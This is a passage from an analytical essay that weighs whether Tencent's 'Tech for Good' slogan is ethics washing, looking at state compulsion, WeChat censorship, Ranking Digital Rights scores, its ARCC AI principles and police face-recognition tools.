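Zeng goes further and argues that social responsibility in China is partly compulsory. Sometimes officials "invite" companies to donate or tell them which projects to carry out, and she compares both to an informal tax. At other times the party sets only a broad goal and lets companies choose how to serve it. She puts the common prosperity pledges in this second group. A company that publicizes compulsory giving may be vain, but it has not used the publicity to escape the obligation. On this reading, the pledges look like compliance that companies publicize, with some freedom to choose the projects.

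*Stakeholder Engagement and ESG in China* (He, 2026) argues that in environmental, social and governance policies, the state's management of companies' performance takes the place of market discipline, while workers, consumers and civil society have few direct ways to press their claims. That helps explain why a Chinese company would address its ethical claims to officials. Investors may also be a poor audience for empty promises. Xu, Liu and Bao (2025) used reports for 2006 to 2022 to build an index of "lip service", the gap between what Chinese companies disclose about social responsibility and what they do. They found that lip service significantly reduces a company's value.

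The charge of ethics washing could still hold if Tencent's obedience earned it lighter treatment from the state. Zeng cites findings that make this conceivable. Companies with better social responsibility records pay lower effective tax rates, and Chinese family firms with poor environmental practices give more to charity. A lawyer in Chongqing also told her that officials might selectively punish a company that refused to take part. The first two findings are correlations, the third comes from a single interview, and none concerns Tencent.

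Regulators' treatment of Tencent in 2021 gives mixed evidence on whether its pledges earned it leniency. By Zeng's figures, it paid only 1.4 million US dollars in antitrust fines that year, compared with Alibaba's 2.8 billion. A critic might see the difference as a reward for Tencent's generosity, but the two companies' offences may have differed greatly in seriousness, and nobody has shown that the pledges affected the fines. The pledges also did not spare Tencent the industry ministry's app inspections that November, so if it was seeking leniency, it got rather little.

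The evidence supports only half of the argument about Tencent's motive. Tencent clearly wanted the state's approval and said so in August 2021, but there is no good evidence that this approval reduced the scrutiny it faced from regulators or anyone else.

### The case for mixing profit and good works

Tencent acknowledges that its motives are partly commercial. Chen argues that a company seeking growth and resilience should build social innovation into its strategy, and describes SSV as the engine for doing so. Elsewhere, Tencent describes the approach as turning care for people into products that solve social problems. The argument is that a company can do more good by using its own skills than by donating money, and will keep doing it for longer if the business also benefits.

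Zhu defends much the same idea, which she calls "business for good". She says companies should use their core capabilities to solve real social problems, creating business value and social value together. Her example is Tencent's early charity work. Tencent donated hardware to schools, then found that some of it sat unused because the schools lacked experienced teachers and educational software. After several experiments, it built an online donation platform. The company set up its charitable foundation in 2007, so its interest in good works also long predates the freeze and the pledges.

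But Zhu's examples don't show that Tencent meets her standard. She warns that chasing short-term profit distorts how companies design algorithms, charge customers and attract new ones. These practices also worry parents about games, yet she doesn't examine them in Tencent's games, or discuss censorship on WeChat. A defender of Tencent would have to show that the company meets her standard in the products that earn its money.

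Tencent also supports academic work on this subject, so sympathetic scholarship calls for some care. It co-published NUS Business School's *Proceedings of Tencent CGS Academic Conference 2025* (2026), from a conference on "Technology for Good" at which Xiao Liming, an SSV vice-president, gave a keynote. The conference drew 134 submissions. Researchers who hope to speak at a company's conference have some reason to be polite about its mission. Tencent's involvement doesn't discredit the conference papers, and it isn't evidence that the company funded Zhu, Zeng, or Li and Zhang.

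Li and Zhang are less impressed by the mixture of aims. They accept that Tencent's social programmes have produced some benefits, but they see SSV increasingly as a new business frontier, where Tencent profits from "the very social fabric it purports to support". Zeng shows how this could happen. Tencent can use WeChat to offer remote medical care and online lessons, attract tourists to villages, sell farm produce by live video, and take the payments. Each service may help people in the countryside, but it also makes WeChat harder to do without.

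Still, a program with a selfish motive can help people. The best example is Tencent's emergency network for cardiac arrest, built with hospitals and ambulance services. It maps nearby defibrillators and lets bystanders act as first responders. In Dongguan, a man collapsed at work when the nearest ambulance was 16 minutes away. Dispatchers sent his colleague a text message that opened a Weixin video call with a doctor, who guided the people there until the man's heartbeat and breathing returned. Chen says the network has saved hundreds of lives and raised survival in the pilot cities from 2 to 17 percent.

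If those numbers are right, the programme is impressive whatever Tencent hoped to gain from it. They are at least consistent with each other, since 15 more survivors in every 100 cases would mean 300 lives saved in about 2,000 cases. But the numbers are Tencent's own, and Chen does not give the number of cases, the dates or a comparison with similar cities outside the pilot. Chen also does not define survival, which could mean a restored heartbeat or leaving hospital alive. Better ambulance services or more defibrillators could have produced part of the rise without Weixin. An independent study could test whether Weixin caused the rise fairly easily, by comparing patients' records in pilot cities and similar cities before and after the network began.

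Even a favourable result would not resolve the complaint about WeChat, and in some ways would make it more pressing, because a person who relies on Weixin in a medical emergency can't easily stop using it over censorship or privacy.

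## Compliance with the state and doubts about Chinese companies' AI principles

Tencent can't easily stop censoring WeChat either, since Chinese law demands it. This is the basis of the compulsion argument, the defence that nobody can blame Tencent for censorship and disclosure that the law forces on it. The argument has four steps:

1. Chinese law makes platforms police what users post and assist the authorities.
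2. No company can refuse and keep operating in China.
3. Nobody is to blame for what they could not avoid.
4. So Tencent's compliance does not show that its slogan is insincere.

### How far compulsion excuses Tencent

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to stop banned information from spreading and to give the police and security agencies technical support. WeChat and other platforms have also removed accounts on the instructions of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for offences that included having "badmouthed financial markets", according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Tencent Holdings Limited*. In 2023 the same regulator fined Tencent over illegal and pornographic content on QQ, according to Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025).

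Even harsh critics accept that Tencent has to obey the state. *Worried about Huawei?*, written in March 2019 by Sarah Cook, an analyst at the American democracy organisation Freedom House, concludes that Tencent's "very survival depends on dutiful adherence to Communist Party directives". Cook describes Tencent as deeply involved in repression. WeChat had closed thousands of independent accounts that published unauthorised news, and the authorities had punished users for mocking Xi Jinping or writing about their religion, sometimes in chats they thought were private.

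Cook also cites the Dutch hacker Victor Gevers, who found that police stations were receiving millions of conversations held on Tencent's apps in internet cafés, along with the users' identities. Three days after Gevers revealed this, Ma took his seat as a delegate to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Cook treats this as Tencent sharing data, though software installed in the cafés could have copied the messages without the company's help. Ma's seat shows that he is close to the state, but not whether he could refuse its demands.

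Cook doesn't decide whether Tencent is "a reluctant or an eager accomplice", because users face the same danger either way. That makes sense in an article advising people whether to use WeChat or own Tencent shares. But the difference matters a great deal in judging whether Tencent is insincere, and Cook's evidence doesn't show which it is.

The third step is a reasonable moral principle, but it covers only what Tencent could not avoid. Nothing in Citizen Lab's study suggests that an official ordered Tencent to use foreign users' files for censorship in China. Vague rules and heavy penalties probably do push companies to do more than the law requires, but a company that chooses how to respond to that pressure is still responsible for its choice. Tencent did not claim that it was compelled when the study came out, but this proves little, since a Chinese company may not be able to say so safely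 in public.

Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology companies on their published policies, concluded in 2018 that Tencent could, without any change in the law, disclose more about how it handles and secures user data. It noted that Tencent's terms for overseas users were usually more detailed than those for mainland users. According to the project, the mainland terms a year earlier had let Tencent close accounts for implicating the company in political and public events.

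Legal compulsion may excuse Tencent's compliance with the state, but it doesn't make the company's public claims true. Tencent could have promised only to offer useful services within Chinese law. Zeng found that officials expect companies to do good works, but nobody has shown that they required this slogan or the privacy claims that came with it. Lau, the Tencent executive, said in 2019 that the company must uphold its integrity "above the requirements of the law", according to WARC. Sharma's *Tech companies must stop hacking their own users' data for commercial gain* quotes Lau as saying that the biggest trespassers online are companies that trespass on their own users. Because Tencent claimed a standard higher than the law, it can't answer critics who hold it to that standard by saying that it followed the law.

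Compulsion therefore excuses much of Tencent's censorship inside China, and that censorship is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe. Compulsion doesn't excuse the use of foreign users' files or make Tencent's statements about privacy accurate.

### The Ranking Digital Rights scores

In 2022 Tencent scored 25 percent in the Ranking Digital Rights index, tying with Amazon for last place. It got 36 percent for privacy, 15 for freedom of expression and 13 for governance, which covers how a company oversees its effects on users' rights. It published nothing on how it handled government requests for censorship or user data. Ranking Digital Rights found this unsurprising because China's laws and politics discourage such disclosure. Tencent did not answer an invitation to respond to the findings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tencent did not respond to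 Ranking Digital Rights Scorecard 2022* (2022).

By 2025 Tencent had risen to 30 percent and 11th place out of 14, just above Samsung at 28 percent and Amazon and the Russian company VK at 27, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *ByteDance Ltd*. Most of the progress was in governance, where Tencent gained nearly 15 points and made its first commitment to human rights. On 30 August 2023 it had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme in which companies pledge to respect human rights and other principles, according to UN Global Compact's *Company Information*.

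Tencent's record on government demands barely changed. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) states that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent "kept their long-held silence" on demands to restrict content or hand over data. Yet Global Voices found that Tencent had pledged to "carefully review" government demands for user information and to tell users about them where the law allows. These accounts can both be true if the silence concerns the demands themselves, since Tencent describes a procedure but doesn't report how many demands it receives or how often it complies. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* gives the companies assessed an average score of 41 percent on government demands, with Google's parent, Alphabet, highest at 82 and Samsung lowest at 8.

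In its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025* (2026), Tencent promises documented processes, legal review and respect for users' "legitimate rights and interests" when it handles data requests, but the passage gives no figures. Half of the companies in Ranking Digital Rights' index likewise published no report on the number and types of demands for user data, according to its *Executive Summary* (2025).

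The index measures what companies publish, so a higher score can reflect real reform or better messaging. The 2025 edition covers policies in force on 1 August 2024, and the organisation that runs it says it is unclear how the Chinese companies' new policies work in practice. Jie Zhang, in *Why Chinese tech giants are racing to improve transparency*, attributes the improvement to outside pressure, including from investors. In 2022 the ratings firm Sustainalytics downgraded Tencent over its role in Chinese censorship, and dozens of funds then sold more than a billion dollars' worth of its shares.

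The order of events supports this explanation. In May 2023, Federated Hermes raised Tencent's low index score with the company, along with Sustainalytics' allegation that it had breached Principle 2 of the UN Global Compact. That principle tells companies not to be complicit in human rights abuses. Tencent joined the compact three months later. It now prints Principle 2 at the start of the product governance chapter in its annual report, where it also endorses the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects free expression.

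That chapter also lists the illegal and harmful content Tencent bans, such as fraud, terrorism, pornography and misinformation. The list doesn't mention criticism of the government or the names of dissidents. An investor who read only this would not learn why WeChat blocked messages about Liu Xiaobo. This omission comes closer to ethics washing than anything in Tencent's dealings with regulators, because investors were threatening to leave and Sustainalytics later improved Tencent's rating. But if the new data procedures that Sustainalytics credited work, Tencent earned at least part of the upgrade.

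### Available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable

Tencent's promises about AI began with four principles. Ma proposed in late 2018 that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, according to the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019). Si Xiao, the head of Tencent's research institute, abbreviated the principles in English as ARCC, pronounced "ark" as in Noah's ark.

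Tencent Research Institute gives the fullest wording of the principles. "Available" means as many people as possible should benefit, without bias. "Reliable" covers testing, security and privacy. "Comprehensible" means people should get an explanation of decisions AI makes about them, a way to challenge those decisions, and relief if AI harms them. "Controllable" means humans stay in charge, benefits substantially outweigh risks, and developers define the limits of what AI may do.

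The same document lists both "political security" and freedom of expression among the things AI should respect. In Chinese official usage, political security generally includes the Communist Party's hold on power. A WeChat system that blocks a cartoon of a dissident protects political security but violates freedom of expression. The institute doesn't say which takes priority, so Green's criticism of abstract ethics codes applies here.

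In another respect, Tencent's principles don't fit Green's account. The companies Green describes offered ethics as a substitute for law, whereas the institute calls ethics "just the beginning" and sets out rules ranging from self-regulation through binding regulation to criminal and international law. According to *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (Lau, 2019), Ma also submitted seven motions to the legislature in March 2019, the most important of which called for promoting technology ethics and "following the path of Tech for Good". Promoting the company's slogan there was certainly good publicity, but it doesn't suggest an attempt to keep lawmakers away from the subject.

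The four principles had some effect inside the company. According to Federated Hermes, Tencent's 2023 policy on AI data is based on them and binds all of its businesses. Tencent also published a report on explainable AI in 2021, the first of its kind in China, and led work on an industry standard for face recognition.

In its report for 2025, Tencent set out five Responsible AI Principles. They commit the company to AI that serves humanity, to managing risks such as privacy breaches and unfair algorithms, to safety red lines, to telling users what AI can't do, and to working with the rest of the industry. The principles cover management more than rights, and they leave out freedom of expression, the right to challenge a decision and relief for victims, all of which were in the institute's earlier version. Tencent may still hold to the older principles, but the new ones give users less to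 cite if they want to complain about a decision by one of its AI systems.

### Finding missing children

In 2019, Lau defended Tencent's approach by arguing that Chinese companies had so far concentrated on solid achievements instead of general principles. His example was face recognition that helps to find missing children.

In 2017, Tencent's YouTu laboratory and the police in Sichuan province trained a model to generate images of how missing children might look ten years later. In their first search of police data, the model matched four of ten children who had been abducted a decade earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI reunites son with family but raises questions in China about ethics*. China Daily puts the Sichuan figure at 13 children and reports that the technology helped find more than 800 missing people in a trial in Fujian province.

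However, the tool compares faces with police records, and the police can use the same technology to look for anyone. Chen Shiqu, a senior official in the Ministry of Public Security, told China Daily that the technology would go to every public security department in the country. Chinese authorities have also sought face recognition for other purposes. Healy (2021) describes a draft standard from the same ministry, uncovered in 2017, that listed the recognition of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, among the functions of police cameras. In 2021 Henan province ordered a system to track journalists and gave the contract to the software company Neusoft, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese province to use facial recognition to track foreign journalists and others*. Neither case involves Tencent, and none of these accounts shows that police used its missing-children system against anyone.

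Errors also matter more when the system is used to find suspects rather than missing children. Chen Shiqu put its accuracy at up to 96 percent, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Zawya's *AI for Good will transform humanity at scale* reports that Tencent's software could compare 50 million images a second. If such a system wrongly matched one face in 100,000, a search of 50 million images would produce about 500 false matches. A false match in the search for a child means a disappointed family and some wasted police work, but in the search for a suspect it could lead to a wrongful arrest.

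The four principles offer little help here. The system is available to people who badly need it and is under human control, but the police are the ones controlling it. The research institute's version calls on developers to define the "boundary of AI application" but doesn't specify who sets that boundary when the customer is the state. Zeng Liaoyuan, a Chinese academic quoted in the South China Morning Post, raised the same problem about a similar search by another company, asking whether such a tool is good "for the entire society". Tencent could answer by publishing a contract that limits the system to finding missing people and lets outsiders audit the searches. That would be the best available evidence that its principles can restrain a powerful customer.

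### Who enforces the principles

The wider doubt about Chinese companies' AI principles is that they restrain companies but not the state, and that no independent body enforces them. Tencent's oversight is mostly internal. Its AI Technical Committee consists of technical leads from its business groups, and its technical, security, operations and legal staff review models before release. Tencent Cloud holds an outside certificate, ISO 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and a company can meet it without showing that any particular model is safe.

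Tencent was also among the first to sign the AI Security Commitment of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which Chinese companies began signing in December 2024. By Tencent's account, signatories pledge to build safety into research and applications, giving priority to evaluation benchmarks, supply chains and application testing. The alliance is only partly independent. New America's *Translation* of an earlier pledge by the alliance describes the alliance as apparently "pseudo-official". A research academy of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the institutions that founded it, and Tencent is one of its 29 vice-chairs. The ministry put Tencent's apps under inspection in 2021, so it could probably make Tencent honor the commitment if it wanted to, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it had.

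Published test results would help, but Tencent's 2025 report contains few. Tencent writes that it uses AI in more than 700 product applications, has run "numerous large-scale internal security drills" and attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. In the chapter on AI, Tencent doesn't say how often those attacks succeeded. It describes its new Hunyuan models, now called Tencent HY, by size and language, without safety scores. However, Tencent has released many of these models openly, so others can test them.

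In the 2025 index, Tencent tied for the lowest score on algorithmic transparency, at 8 percent. It has since published a guide to how Weixin's video recommendations work, too late to affect that score.

### What can be said for the Chinese approach

One reply to the sceptics is that binding rules back the principles. Tencent's privacy disclosures multiplied when the Personal Information Protection Law took effect. Since 2022 a regulation has forced companies to give the government details of their algorithms, and Tencent labels AI-generated content because Chinese rules require it. Green's Western examples mostly lack such backing. This is a strong answer to the complaint that nobody enforces anything, but it doesn't answer the complaint about censorship, which is ordered by the same state that enforces these rules.

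The state's principles and Tencent's also use some of the same terms. In June 2019 a Chinese expert group called for AI that is safe, "reliable, and controllable" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2019). Ma had used two of these terms the year before, though that doesn't show who borrowed from whom. The overlap suggests that Tencent's principles are not just meant to impress foreign readers, and that they are unlikely to put Tencent in conflict with the government.

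A second defence is that Chinese principles reflect different priorities. Ma put availability first, and Lau talked mostly about giving poor areas access to good doctors and teachers. Lau said about 40 percent of users of Tencent's tutoring service were students in smaller cities. A company can sincerely care more about access to medicine than about the right to criticise officials. But Tencent has also promised privacy, and its research institute included freedom of expression in the principles, so critics who hold Tencent to these promises are not imposing a foreign standard.

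The third defence, that Western companies fail the same tests, is well supported. No company scored above 50 percent in the 2025 index. X lost more than 14 points, the largest fall in the index's history, while Tencent gained. Apple and Amazon scored exactly as poorly as Tencent on algorithmic transparency. But the American companies still disclose more about how they respond to governments, which is the part of the comparison most relevant to WeChat.

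Apple's dispute with Britain shows why such openness matters. According to Ranking Digital Rights, the British government pressed Apple in 2025 to build a way into users' encrypted data, and Apple responded by withdrawing its Advanced Data Protection tool from British users. They lost some security, but they could see this and store their files elsewhere. Chinese law might prevent Tencent from being equally open with users in China. It is much less clear what prevented Tencent from telling users in Canada or Belgium that WeChat was checking their files for political content.
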